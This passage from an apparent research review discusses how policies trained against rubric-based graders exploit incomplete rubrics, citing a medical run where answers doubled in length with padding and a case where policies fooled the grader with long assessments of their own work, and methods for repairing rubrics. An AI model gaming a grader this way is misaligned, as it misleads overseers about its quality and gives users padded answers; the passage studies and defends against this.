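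This signal also can't detect an incomplete rubric, because it compares the policy's ordinary answers with answers written to satisfy the rubric. In the strong-grader medical run, the signal kept improving to the end, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Adding what the rubric leaves out

One way to correct an incomplete rubric is to change its criteria or weights during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite Rezaei and colleagues, who argue that a rubric written in advance can miss faults that appear only as the policy changes. Their method compares pairs of responses during training and uses the differences to update the rubric. In the medical run, such a method might have added a criterion against padding once the answers had doubled in length. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating the rubric during training, adding criteria for faults and changing the weights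 as next steps, but they tested none of these, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gap they would close.

Developers can also add penalties for known faults before training, as He and colleagues did after their policies learned to fool the grader with long assessments of their own work. Yang and colleagues object that writing such criteria adds to the cost of a rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in model-written rubrics before training, and developers could combine it with dropout.

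Fixing a rubric before training covers only the faults that somebody expects. Updating it during training can address new faults, but only if whoever compares the answers notices them. A comparison based on the existing rubric could easily miss the padding in the medical run, since the panel models preferred the padded answers whenever they judged with that rubric.
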